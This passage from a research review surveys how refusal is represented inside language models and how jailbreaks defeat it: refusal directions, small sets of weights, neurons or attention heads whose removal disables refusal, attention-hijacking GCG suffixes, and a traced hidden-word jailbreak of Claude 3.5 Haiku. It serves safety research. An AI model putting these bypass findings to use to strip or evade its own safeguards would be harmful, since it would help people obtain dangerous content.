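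For GPT-OSS, Reblitz-Richardson tried three directions on held-out requests from a range of categories. A direction from the end of the prompt turned 4% of refusals into coherent compliance, and one from the last token of the model's written reasoning turned none. A third, averaged over the reasoning, stopped 88% of refusals, but only by making the text incoherent. A model that can't write coherently can't refuse, so the 88% isn't evidence that this direction carries refusal.

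GPT-OSS may still have a bottleneck despite these three failures. A gradient search like Wollschläger and colleagues' might find a better direction, or refusal might depend on a few directions together. Removing the whole narrow channel before the answer would test the second possibility, but it could easily damage other behaviour.

Refusal in GPT-OSS may also depend on the reasoning the model writes. When Reblitz-Richardson inserted arguments that a request was acceptable into this reasoning, the model answered 6 of 10 requests it had consistently refused, and 5 of 10 in a repeat. Inserting arguments that a request was harmful made it refuse 7 of 7 harmless requests.

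In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) separated the influence of the refusal direction from that of written reasoning in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a smaller model that also reasons in writing. They took 100 harmful requests that the model had refused and steered it against the refusal direction, changed its written reasoning, or did both.

| Steering | Written reasoning | Requests answered |
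|---|---|---|
| none | original | 0% |
| yes | original | 39% |
| yes | none | 70% |
| none | rewritten earlier under steering | 48% |
| yes | rewritten under steering | 94% |

If steering and rewritten reasoning acted independently on each request, together they would succeed on about 68% of requests. They actually succeeded on 94%, which suggests that when only the activations or only the written reasoning favours compliance, the other often preserves the refusal. Yang and colleagues conclude that the two carry refusal jointly, though they tested only this model.

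However, they reached 94% by steering along one direction. The steering changed the reasoning as the model wrote it, then also acted on the final answer. So this model may still have a bottleneck that affects both, and an experiment that kept the original reasoning in place would miss most of its influence.

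## Can the weights responsible for safety be found?

The refusal direction is a pattern in a model's activations, but safety training changes the weights. Fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further for a new purpose, also changes the weights and often weakens refusal as a side effect. *NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models that developers had adapted for purposes such as medical advice, finance and mathematics. Jailbreaks succeeded in 53.8% of attempts on average, compared with 44.5% for the original models. If a small set of weights were responsible for refusal, a developer could freeze those weights during fine-tuning and let the rest change.

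### Ranking weights by their effect on refusal

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, made an early and influential attempt to find such a set. They studied two Llama-2 chat models and collected harmful requests that the smaller one had refused. For each weight *w*, they estimated how much these refusals depended on it:

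$$I(w) = \text{average of } \left|\, w \times \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} \,\right|$$

The loss *L* is low when the model gives the refusal a high probability. The derivative measures how fast the loss changes as the weight changes, so multiplying it by *w* estimates the effect of setting the weight to zero. This method can score billions of weights at once with little computation, but it scores each weight separately. If two weights can compensate for each other, removing either one changes little, so both can receive low scores.

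The highest-scoring weights mattered for much more than refusal. Removing them lowered the smaller model's average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests from 0.58 to about 0.35. Random guessing would score about 0.375, so the model had lost essentially all of its measured ability. It also couldn't write refusals, because it had lost its general command of language.

Wei and colleagues therefore scored the weights a second time, using ordinary instructions and answers. They took the top *q*% of weights for refusal and left out any that were also in the top *p*% for general ability:

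$$S_{\text{safety only}} = S_{\text{refusal}}(q) \setminus S_{\text{general}}(p)$$

Removing fewer than 3% of the weights in this way raised the attack success rate from zero to over 90%, while accuracy stayed above 0.5. In a model with 7 billion weights, 3% is still about 200 million. A weight matrix is also a sum of rank-one matrices, each with outputs along a single direction, and removing fewer than 100 of these 4,096 ranks (about 2.5%) had a similar effect.

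A drop in accuracy from the original 0.58 to 0.5 would erase almost 40% of the model's advantage over random guessing. The team also counted an attack as successful whenever the answer contained no typical refusal phrase, so garbled text could count as compliance. The best rank-level result is more convincing because accuracy stayed at 0.58 while the attack success rate reached 71% for direct requests and 97% for requests with an optimized suffix.

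Wei and colleagues also compared their ranking with a simpler way of finding safety components. They trained a classifier on each attention head's activations to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The classifiers were more than 95% accurate for over half of the heads, but removing the best-scoring heads was a less effective way to disable refusal than using their ranking, so many heads contain information about harm that refusal doesn't depend on.

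Some recent estimates are far smaller than 3%. Studies from 2026, including *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* by Kazemi, Chegini and Safi, report that disabling very few neurons, in some models only one, can undo refusal.

Researchers have also looked for the weights that produce harmful answers once a jailbreak has got past refusal. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) ranked weights by how much they helped a model write such answers, again leaving out those needed for ordinary tasks. Removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, sharply reduced harmful answers under several jailbreaks. Weights found using one type of harm, such as malware, also affected other types, such as hate speech. Removing the next weights in the ranking, or random weights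 of similar size, did not have the same effect.

This is good evidence that something related to safety is localized. The same procedure failed to separate factual knowledge from other abilities, so it doesn't find a removable set of weights for every ability. The separation was also clearer in safety-trained models than in their pretrained versions, which suggests that safety training helps create it. However, the edited models refused more harmless requests and became somewhat worse at following instructions. Orgad and colleagues claim only that these weights are necessary for harmful answers. They can't be sufficient, because a model with no other weights would produce nothing coherent.

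### Do different datasets lead to the same weights?

If a safety region is a property of the model, researchers should find the same region whichever harmful requests they start from. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested this for four published methods. The first, from Wei and colleagues, ranks individual weights and has two scoring rules. The other three select neurons (whole rows or columns of a weight matrix), layers, and weights in LoRA matrices, which are small matrices added to a model to fine-tune it with less compute.

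For each method, the team used ten datasets of harmful requests and compared the resulting sets by intersection over union (IoU):

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|S_1 \cap S_2 \cap \cdots \cap S_{10}|}{|S_1 \cup S_2 \cup \cdots \cup S_{10}|}$$

The IoU is the number of parts that a method selected every time, divided by the number it selected at least once. It is 1 if all ten sets are identical and 0 if no part is in all ten. The ranges below cover several models and, for individual weights, several cutoffs.

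| What the method selects | IoU | IoU without parts needed for general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, by effect on the loss | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Weights, by effect on a layer's output | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| Neurons | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| LoRA weights, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39, 0.45 | 0.08, 0.09 |
| LoRA weights, Mistral-7B | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Layers | not reproduced | not reproduced |

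The first stage of the layer method finds the layers where activations for harmful and ordinary requests begin to differ, and its results were consistent across the ten datasets. The second stage narrows this range by strengthening or weakening layers and counting how often the model refuses harmless requests. Li and colleagues couldn't reproduce the second stage, and they did not find a unique set of layers with three datasets.

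IoU becomes stricter as the number of sets grows, so a value of 0.28 across ten datasets can reflect substantial agreement. Suppose each dataset yields 100 weights, of which 80 appear in every set and 20 appear in no other. Any two sets then have an IoU of 80/120, or 0.67, while all ten together have an IoU of 80/280, or 0.29. Ten random selections of 1% of the weights would have almost no overlap, so the methods evidently find a stable group of weights.

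The last column of the table shows that much of this stable part isn't specific to safety. In Llama-2-7B, removing the neurons needed for general ability lowered the IoU of the neuron sets from 0.62 to 0.16. If the ten sets contained 100 different neurons, with 62 common to all of them, about 55 of those 62 would have to be removed to lower the IoU to 0.16 (7 out of 45), even if no other neurons were removed. So almost nine in ten of the neurons that the method found every time were also important for ordinary tasks.

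The remaining overlap depended on the data. Li and colleagues tested the neuron method by adding ten datasets one by one. The IoU fell by only 3.3% when the last dataset added was one of the nine from the same source, but by 23.7% when it was the one from a different source. The methods that rank individual weights also gave more similar sets when the harmful requests were closer in meaning, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77. These methods seem to detect the topics of the requests as well as the model's way of refusing them.

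Behrouzi and colleagues report much better agreement. They trained simple classifiers to tell harmful requests from harmless ones and selected the neurons that most increased a classifier's estimate of harm. The neuron sets selected using two datasets of harmful requests had an average IoU of 0.90 across ten models. Li and colleagues compared ten sets instead of two, which could explain much of the difference. If each set again consists of a shared core and some neurons of its own, an IoU of 0.90 between two sets corresponds to about 0.65 among ten, which is within the range in the table. Behrouzi and colleagues also used the same harmless requests both times and didn't remove neurons needed for general ability, which may have increased the overlap further.

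They found less agreement, 0.77 on average, when they kept the data the same and changed only the random seed for training the classifier. They attribute this to redundant neurons and to neurons ranked near the cutoff. Some disagreement between safety regions may therefore have little to do with safety, because tiny differences decide which of many similar neurons rank above the cutoff.

### Why strong directions also affect usefulness

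A safety region might consist of directions in the space of weights, each involving many weights. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models (*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, 2025). They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version to get the total change from this training. They then split the change into directions and ranked them by the size of the change along each.

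Next, they trained the safety-trained model further on mathematics problems, on harmful answers, or on a mixture with 20% harmful examples. This produced a second change in the weights, Δ. If *P* is the projection onto the largest directions from the first change, the second change splits into two parts:

$$\Delta = P\Delta + (I - P)\Delta$$

The team added only one part to the model's weights, then measured accuracy on school mathematics problems and rated harmfulness from 1 to 5. If the largest directions were specific to safety, keeping or removing them should have affected harmfulness much more than mathematics accuracy.

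Accuracy and harmfulness rose and fell together. With the mixed data, the full change raised the smallest Qwen model's accuracy from 0.47 to 0.60 and its harmfulness from 1.55 to 2.16. Keeping only the part in the top half of the directions raised them to 0.55 and 1.80, while random directions raised them less, to 0.52 and 1.68. Removing the top directions reduced harmfulness no faster than removing random ones, but it reduced accuracy in mathematics faster.

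Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the top directions are simply those in which a change to the weights has a large effect on behaviour. Suppose a step of 1 along direction A changes the model's behaviour by 5, while the same step in any other direction changes it by 1. Training on mathematics and training on harmful answers each move the weights by 0.2 along A and 0.8 elsewhere. In both cases, direction A accounts for 1.0 of a total effect of 1.8, so removing it makes both kinds of training 56% less effective. In the experiments, too, the top directions contained similar shares of the helpful and harmful changes.

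Wei and colleagues did find ranks that they could remove with little loss of ability, perhaps because they ranked directions differently. They ranked them by what the model uses when it refuses, then excluded those it also needs for other tasks. Ponkshe and colleagues ranked them by how much training had changed the weights, and the largest changes are not necessarily the ones that produce refusal.

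The results also don't rule out a single refusal direction. Ponkshe and colleagues compared the main directions of different weight changes, and of activations on harmful and ordinary requests, and found no overlap particular to safety. But their measure averages over many directions, so one decisive direction would barely affect it. For example, if two sets of 100 directions have exactly one in common and are otherwise at right angles, their overlap is only 0.01.

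### What training changes inside the model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method of preference training, gives a model pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely. An earlier explanation of how DPO makes models less toxic was that it reduces the activation of a few "toxic neurons", whose outputs promote abusive words. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested this in four models by activation patching. They set selected neurons in each pre-DPO model to their average activations after DPO.

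In Llama-3.1-8B, DPO reduced the average toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.241. Patching the 256 most toxic neurons reduced it only to 0.488, achieving 3% of DPO's effect. In the other models, this share ranged from 2.5% to 24%. Patching the neurons whose output had shifted away from toxicity, which were slightly more than half of all MLP neurons in each model, reduced the Llama score to 0.278, achieving 85% of the effect.

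DPO barely changed each neuron's output weights, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 before and after. It reduced toxicity through many small shifts in activation, partly offset by opposite shifts in the remaining neurons. In two models, patching only the helpful shifts reduced toxicity more than DPO did, as one would expect without the opposing shifts. So the effect of this kind of safety training is distributed over many neurons, even though all the shifts can be measured along one toxicity direction. The experiment tested how models continue toxic passages, and refusal of harmful requests might work differently.

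Training can also remove refusal, and models that end up equally compliant can differ greatly inside. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) compared three ways of making Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B comply with harmful requests: supervised training on harmful answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance, and editing the weights to remove the refusal direction. All three brought harmfulness close to the maximum score. They then measured how far the activations had moved from the original model's and tested whether putting the original refusal direction back would restore refusal.

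| Method | Accuracy in mathematics (Qwen, Llama) | Change in activations | Effect of restoring the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 83.8%, 76.9% | – | – |
| Supervised training | 74.6%, 2.4% | largest, in all layers | almost none |
| Reinforcement learning | 83.7%, 77.5% | smallest, mainly in later layers | partial |
| Removing the direction | 84.7%, 77.0% | differs between the models | strong |

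After reinforcement learning, the models complied with harmful requests but still rated them as policy violations that a safe assistant should refuse. After supervised training, these judgments collapsed. Asking Qwen to reflect on safety before answering reduced harmfulness much more after reinforcement learning (from 5.0 to 1.0) than after supervised training (from 4.8 to 4.1). In Llama, the reductions were almost the same, from 5.0 to 2.7 after reinforcement learning and from 4.9 to 2.5 after supervised training.

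The wide changes after supervised training may partly reflect how long it lasted. Kabir and Tiganj had to continue it until compliance approached the level of the other models, and they didn't match the training settings or repeat the runs. After this training, a Llama model solved 2.4% of mathematics problems, so it had lost far more than refusal. This objection applies less to the contrast between the other two methods, because both left ability in mathematics almost intact. Restoring the direction largely reverses the weight edit, so it is unsurprising that this worked on the edited model. Its partial success after reinforcement learning suggests that this training also changed how the rest of the model responds to the direction.

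### How a small set can suffice without being unique

Suppose again that a model refuses whenever a signal exceeds 5, and that 200 of its 100,000 neurons each add 0.05, for a total of 10. Any 101 of these neurons supply 5.05, enough for a refusal. Removing any 101 leaves 4.95, so the model complies. A researcher who finds one such set could correctly report that 0.1% of the model's neurons are sufficient for refusal and that disabling them stops the model from refusing.

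A second researcher could report the same result for a different set. Two random sets of 101 neurons would share about 51, for an IoU of 0.34, and ten such sets would probably have no neuron common to all ten. In real models, *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) similarly found sets of neurons that were each sufficient for refusal but had an average overlap of only 0.26.

The 200 neurons in this example do form a region, and combining many searches could map it. A real model is unlikely to have such a clear boundary. Contributions to refusal decrease gradually, as they did among the attention heads of OLMo-3-7B, and many of the components that contribute also serve general ability. Li and colleagues allow for a safety region without a precise edge. They also suggest that other neurons may take over when someone constrains the ones already found.

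Training can also build refusal into randomly chosen weights. Yu and colleagues safety-trained Llama-3-8B, updating only the neurons in one of their sets. The attack success rate on a standard collection of harmful requests fell from about 50% to 5.5%. Training the same number of randomly chosen neurons was less effective, but still lowered the rate to 20.3%.

A more serious problem with freezing weights to protect refusal is that fine-tuning can also undo refusal by changing other weights. Wei and colleagues froze the top-ranked safety weights of the smaller Llama-2 model and then fine-tuned it on ordinary instructions. With ten examples, freezing 67% of the weights reduced the attack success rate for direct requests from 53% to 23%. With a hundred examples, it reduced the rate only from 94% to 89%, so changes to the remaining third of the weights were enough to override most refusals.

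## What does a successful jailbreak change inside a language model?

A successful jailbreak changes a model's activations but not its weights, whereas fine-tuning can undo refusal by changing the weights. Researchers can therefore run the same model on a plain request that it refuses and a disguised version that it answers, and look for the point where the activations diverge.

### How a suffix takes over the last few tokens

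Some jailbreaks append a gibberish-looking suffix to a harmful request. A search program optimizes the suffix to make the model begin its answer with a phrase of agreement. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) used GCG, the best-known method of this kind, to generate 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B. They optimized each suffix on a single request, then tried the suffixes on 741 harmful requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

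In these prompts, the request comes first, then the suffix, then the chat template tokens that lead into the answer. Attention heads in these models copy information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the suffix can affect only the template tokens and the answer, not how the model represents the request.

Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful attacks and, in every layer, blocked attention from the suffix to one later group of tokens at a time. Nearly all the attacks failed when they blocked attention to the template tokens, but few failed when they blocked attention to any other group, such as the opening words of the answer.

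Part of this result follows from the transformer architecture. The model computes the first token of its answer at the last template token. If no template token can attend to the suffix, the suffix has almost no effect on the first word, and an answer that begins "I cannot" usually continues as a refusal.

The team therefore supplied the first word themselves. The block still stopped nearly all the attacks, whether the answer began with "Sure" or a meaningless token. With a longer phrase of agreement, it stopped more than 60% of attacks for most suffixes. Later tokens in the answer could attend directly to the suffix in all these tests, but that usually wasn't enough for the attack to succeed. So the suffix must do more at the template tokens than produce an agreeable first word.

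The team next tested whether changing attention's output at the template tokens is enough to make a failed attack succeed. They paired 300 failed attacks with successful attacks on the same requests, then ran each failed prompt with those outputs replaced by the ones from the successful run. Most of the attacks then succeeded, even though the prompt still contained the failed suffix. Extending the patch to the first few tokens of the answer raised the success rate only slightly.

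This effect is very localized by input position. But both experiments covered all layers at once, so they don't show which layers or heads matter.

To look at individual layers, Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how much each part of the prompt contributes to what attention writes at the last template token. Let $y_i$ be what all the heads in one layer copy there from token *i*, and let *Y* be the sum over all tokens. The dominance of a group of tokens *T* is

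$$D_T = \frac{\left(\sum_{i \in T} y_i\right) \cdot Y}{\lVert Y \rVert^2}$$

The dominance scores of all the tokens in the prompt add up to 1. Suppose *Y* has length 10, and the suffix contributes 8 along *Y*'s direction, the request 1 and the remaining tokens 1. The suffix then has a dominance score of 0.8 and the request 0.1. A score can exceed 1 if other tokens contribute in the opposite direction.

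In the example Ben-Tov and colleagues describe in detail, the request's influence began fading around layer 7 of the model's 26, and a successful suffix dominated after layer 15. They call this hijacking. Averaged over the upper half of the layers, GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as other kinds of added text, including a handwritten jailbreak.

Suffixes with higher dominance also tended to work on more requests, with a rank correlation of 0.55 at layer 20 across 350 suffixes. The trend persisted when the team used only refused attempts, so it isn't just a by-product of success, but most of the variation remains unexplained. The score also shows only which tokens a contribution comes from, and the team did not determine the directions of the suffix's contribution.

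In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 1,036 pairs of opposite concepts, such as honesty and deception, from the average activations on stories illustrating each concept. In three models with 8 to 9 billion weights, GCG suffixes shifted activations along several safety-related directions at the last special token before the answer. Because so many of the concepts are related, some of these directions probably overlap, and a single change could account for all the shifts.

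If hijacking causes the failure, weakening it should restore refusal. For each prompt, Ben-Tov and colleagues found the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's text to the template tokens and reduced them to a tenth of their strength. The attack success rate fell from 60% to 9.3% in Gemma 2 2B, 16.3% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 23.7% in Llama-3.1-8B. Scores on two general benchmarks fell by at most 2.2 percentage points.

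The strongest links can involve different heads for each prompt, so this repair doesn't identify a fixed set of faulty parts. The suffixes also came from attacks on the undefended models, so the figures provide little evidence about adaptive attacks.

The mechanism also seems to depend on where the adversarial tokens are placed. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) measured attention from the answer to these tokens. When they followed the request, later layers attended to them strongly, as the hijacking account predicts. When they preceded the request, most layers attended mainly to the request, even in successful attacks, and only earlier layers attended more to the adversarial tokens. Tokens at the start may change how the model represents the request, which a suffix can't do, making late attention to the adversarial tokens unnecessary.

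### Weakened heads and persistent heads

Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, found that much of the refusal signal remains during a jailbreak, although we might expect it to disappear if a suffix displaces the request just before the answer. They studied Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct under several kinds of attack, including GCG and attacks written by other language models. They traced the refusal direction in a middle layer back to the attention heads that contribute to it.

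The tracing uses a simple identity. An attention head multiplies what it reads, *x*, by a matrix *W* before writing the result to the residual stream. The part of the result that lies along the refusal direction *r* is

$$(Wx) \cdot r = x \cdot (W^{\top} r)$$

So $W^{\top} r$ is the pattern that the head must read to write along *r*. Heads in earlier layers help write that pattern, so the same step can be repeated for each layer back to the first. The method ignores the MLP neurons, which could be a serious omission given how much they contributed to the refusal direction in OLMo-3-7B.

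For this comparison, Yin and colleagues needed requests that a model refused when asked plainly but answered under attack. From about 10,000 attempts, they obtained 378 pairs of refused and answered prompts for Llama 2 and 176 for Llama 3. The results therefore describe only the few attacks that worked, and they pool several attack methods.

For each head, they compared the distributions of its contribution to the refusal signal on ordinary, harmful and attacked requests. They counted two distributions as different if the overlap was less than half. The table covers the layers up to the one where the tracing began.

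| Model | Heads examined | Responded to harm | Unaffected by attacks | Weakened | Strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 480 | 82 | 43 | 20 | 19 |
| Llama 3 | 416 | 118 | 80 | 21 | 17 |

Attacks weakened only about a fifth of the heads that responded to harm. More than 60% of the weakened heads were in the first four layers, while the strengthened heads were mostly in layers 5 to 12.

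To test whether the weakened heads matter, the team pushed these heads' outputs against the refusal signal on plain harmful requests, which the models otherwise almost always refused. Doing this to eight heads raised the attack success rate from 0% to 95.0% in Llama 3 and 81.6% in Llama 2. With all the weakened heads, it reached 99.5% and 83.7%. Pushing the same number of random heads gave only 4.0% and 10.2%.

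Eight heads are less than 1% of the heads in Llama 3, so this is strong evidence that a very small set of components can control refusal. Yin and colleagues caution that suppressing these heads is enough to bypass refusal, but real attacks may bypass it in other ways. They also chose a suppression strength that worked without destabilizing the text, which may not match how strongly real attacks suppress these heads. Showing that attacks depend on these heads would require restoring their normal outputs during an attack and checking whether the model refuses again.

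The signal that remains during a successful attack is less localized. In the middle and later layers, average activation strength was still 56% of its level on plain harmful requests in Llama 2 and 72% in Llama 3. Suppressing the strengthened heads reduced this remaining activation by only 18% and 14%, respectively, so most of it must have other sources. Because the measure ignores sign, it includes activity both for and against refusal.

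Yin and colleagues then separated the effect of the original request from that of the text the attacker added. The request contributed about equally to the weakened and strengthened heads. The added text lowered the weakened heads' activations by about 1.5 standard deviations and raised the strengthened heads' activations by about as much. These opposite effects were partly to be expected, because the team had sorted the heads by whether attacks lowered or raised their activations. The more informative finding is that the weakened heads still respond to the harmful request, but the added text outweighs that response.

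This also helps explain how the harm signal can persist despite hijacking. In Gemma, a suffix can displace most of the request's influence. In the Llama models, the strengthened heads respond to the attack text itself, so they can keep signalling harm even if little information from the request reaches the end of the prompt. Yin and colleagues used this persistent activity to build a detector of harmful prompts.

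### Continuing the text or refusing

Language models first learn to continue text, and safety training later teaches them to refuse some requests. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied an attack that puts these two tendencies in conflict by making a phrase of agreement look like the beginning of the model's own answer. The model must then either continue from that phrase or refuse.

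Deng and colleagues copied the activations of one attention head at a time between runs with and without the attack, then measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, only a few heads had a large effect, especially in layers 15–17 and 25–27. They then silenced the ten most influential heads one at a time. The attack succeeded more often when they silenced some of these, which they call safety heads, and less often when they silenced others, which they call continuation heads.

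The table gives the attack success rate in Llama 2 on three collections of harmful requests, with three heads of each kind removed or multiplied by five.

| Intervention | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 26.0% | 58.0% |
| Safety heads removed | 34.0% | 38.0% | 75.0% |
| Continuation heads removed | 11.2% | 20.0% | 44.0% |
| Random heads removed | 15.6% | 25.0% | 58.0% |
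| Safety heads × 5 | 4.4% | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| Continuation heads × 5 | 64.2% | 63.0% | 92.0% |

The contrast with random heads shows that these few heads matter. But removing the three continuation heads eliminated only 23% to 30% of the successful attacks, so most of the attack's success doesn't depend on them. Multiplying heads by five had larger effects, but this shows what the heads can do when far more active than usual, not how much they contribute to an ordinary attack.

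Safety heads also had different functions in the two models tested. Deng and colleagues asked the models whether requests were harmful, so the correct response to a harmful request was "Yes", not a refusal. Removing the safety heads from Llama 2 lowered the share of harmful requests it recognised from 89.0% to 51.5%. Removing them from Qwen2.5-7B made no difference, but multiplying them by five lowered recognition from 97.1% to 44.6%. Deng and colleagues conclude that these heads mainly help Llama 2 recognise harm, whereas in Qwen they mainly produce refusals, which can replace the answer "Yes". This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately.

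Deng and colleagues also used the two groups of heads as a defence. At each step, they ran the model normally, with the safety heads amplified, and with the continuation heads amplified. They then adjusted the normal next-token logits by the difference between the two amplified runs:

$$z = z_{\text{normal}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{safety}} - z_{\text{continuation}})$$

In Llama 2, this reduced the attack success rate from 26% to 11% on JailbreakBench and from 58% to 10% on MaliciousInstruct. In Qwen, the rates fell from 36% to 9% and from 68% to 7%. The same procedure with random heads reduced the rate by no more than six percentage points, so the choice of heads mattered. However, the team chose α using the same two collections, which may have inflated the results. Qwen's score for following instructions also fell from 72.5% to 61.6%, and most of that loss occurred with random heads too.

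These experiments cover only one kind of attack on two models with 7 billion weights, and the team limited each answer to 32 tokens. *JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) had already found a similar pattern across seven attack methods and five models. Attacks strengthened components that favour agreement and weakened those that favour refusal. These changes correlated closely with shifts that made the models' activations for harmful requests resemble those for harmless ones. The correlation suggests that competition between agreement and refusal is common in jailbreaks, but it doesn't show that the components cause the shifts.

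### One jailbreak traced through Claude 3.5 Haiku

The experiments on Llama and Qwen mostly compare many prompts at a few chosen places. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic instead followed a single jailbreak through the company's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built an approximate copy of the model in which 30 million learned features replaced the MLP neurons. They then graphed the features that promoted or suppressed a chosen output token, and tested parts of the graph by changing features in the original model.

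In the jailbreak, the user hid the word "bomb" in the initials of other words and asked how to make one. Claude wrote out the word and started explaining, but refused in the next sentence.

When someone asked directly how to make a bomb, features for bombs and for the word "make" activated features for making a bomb. These activated features for harmful requests, which led to refusal. In the graph for the jailbreak, separate features extracted the individual letters of the hidden word, and each contributed to the output. The graph showed no feature that represented the whole word before Claude wrote it, so the usual chain leading to refusal did not start.

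Even after writing the word, Claude didn't refuse immediately. Features for bombs were active by then, but those for making a bomb were not, and the two most relevant harmful-request features reached only about 30% and 10% of the levels they had reached on the direct question. The features for making a bomb became active only when Claude restated the request at the start of its explanation.

To test this account, Lindsey and colleagues activated one of these features earlier, when Claude had just written the hidden word. This activated harmful-request features and could make Claude refuse immediately. Activating more general bomb features raised the probability of refusal to only 6%. So Claude apparently failed to combine the topic with what the user wanted to know about it. However, the intervention that could cause refusal set the feature to ten times its later strength, so it doesn't show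 that normal activation at that point would have been enough.

Claude did not stop answering as soon as it recognised the harmful request, because it had already begun a sentence. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a less technical account of the same work, describes a tension between grammatical coherence and safety mechanisms. When the sentence ended, features that mark a new sentence combined with harmful-request features to promote the word "However", which introduced the refusal.

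The graph did not fully explain this late refusal. When Lindsey and colleagues switched off the new-sentence features but kept the original attention patterns, Claude usually refused without saying "However". When they let the attention patterns change as well, Claude continued to comply. An important part of the mechanism therefore involved which tokens the attention heads attended to. Their method takes attention patterns from the original run and doesn't explain how those patterns arise.

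The graphs also leave out inactive features, so they couldn't show why refusal failed to start earlier. Where the learned features don't reproduce the model's activations, the graphs contain "error nodes", which have no interpretation. Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases.

A follow-up in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), which describes its results as preliminary, examined a similar prompt that failed. It spelled out the hidden word letter by letter, and Claude refused immediately. This time the graph led from features for bombs to features for harmful requests, with no features specific to making a bomb. Claude also refused a harmless version that asked how to detect a bomb, and described it as a request about creating weapons. After beginning with "I do not provide",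 Claude apparently completed the sentence by naming something it would normally refuse to provide, so grammatical coherence favoured refusal in this case. Much of the input to the harmful-request features came from error nodes, so the graph did not show the original cause.

The two prompts were similarly worded and on the same topic, but their graphs differed in an important step. A circuit found with one prompt may therefore explain little about how the model processes another, even on the same topic.

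### Comparing the locations

| Study | Tokens | Layers | Heads | Directions or features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben-Tov and colleagues | last template tokens | blocked and patched all layers together; dominance rose in later layers | did not identify particular heads | left open |
| Yin and colleagues | end of the prompt | weakened heads mostly in the first four layers; strengthened heads mostly in 5–12 | 20–21 weakened, 17–19 strengthened | one refusal direction |
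| Deng and colleagues | boundary between prompt and answer | 15–17 and 25–27 in Llama 2 | a few safety and continuation heads | did not use a direction |
| Lindsey and colleagues | several points during the answer | followed features across layers | did not explain attention patterns | many features |

The first three studies point to the boundary between prompt and answer. Blocking and patching provide direct evidence that this location matters for the suffix attacks. Yin and colleagues measured head outputs only at the end of the prompt, so they would have missed any later effect. The Claude example shows that such effects exist, since the model recognised the request only after it had begun to answer.

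Differences in method explain much of the studies' apparent disagreement about which layers are involved. In Llama 2, Yin and colleagues traced the refusal direction backwards from layer 14, so their search excluded the later layers where Deng and colleagues found the most influential heads. The two teams also studied different attacks. Early heads might weaken the refusal signal, and later heads might then determine whether the model continues or refuses, but no one has tested that sequence by intervening on both groups of heads in the same attack.

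Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, found layers in several models where jailbreaks look different from ordinary prompts, but they warn that these differences don't show which layer causes a jailbreak. When they bypassed the layers with the strongest signs of an attack, they blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts. But they did this in a Llama model that had already lost its refusal training, so the result can't show how an attack overcomes refusal.

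The choice of direction also affects how localized an attack appears. Yin and colleagues looked for heads that contribute to one refusal direction and found a small group that could disable refusal. Lindsey and colleagues, who didn't start from a single direction, traced Claude's responses to 200 harmful prompts and found several dozen features that repeatedly influenced refusal. These features formed loose groups, consistent with the cones of refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found. If refusal in the Llama models also depends on several directions, the eight heads may be one of several small groups that an attack could suppress.

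## Do different jailbreaks work in the same way?

The experiments on suffixes and attention heads each covered one or a few kinds of attack, but jailbreaks also use role-play, ciphers, rewording and long conversations. If all of these have the same effect inside the model, a developer could detect even new attacks by watching for that effect, but if their effects differ, a repair for one may do nothing against another.

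### Predicting which attacks will succeed

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) looked for an effect that jailbreaks share by trying to predict from a model's activations whether an attack would succeed. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and report 10,800 attempts (35 × 300 is 10,500, so the total may include the unaltered requests). They ran these on five open models with roughly 3 to 8 billion weights. The median success rate across methods was 2% to 26%, depending on the model, but the best method exceeded 90% on Ministral-8B, which had no explicit safety training.

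For each attempt, they averaged the residual stream at the last token of the prompt over all layers. They then trained classifiers to predict from this vector whether the model would comply. On new attempts with the same methods, the classifiers were over 80% accurate in three models and at least 70% accurate in the other two, compared with 50% for guessing.

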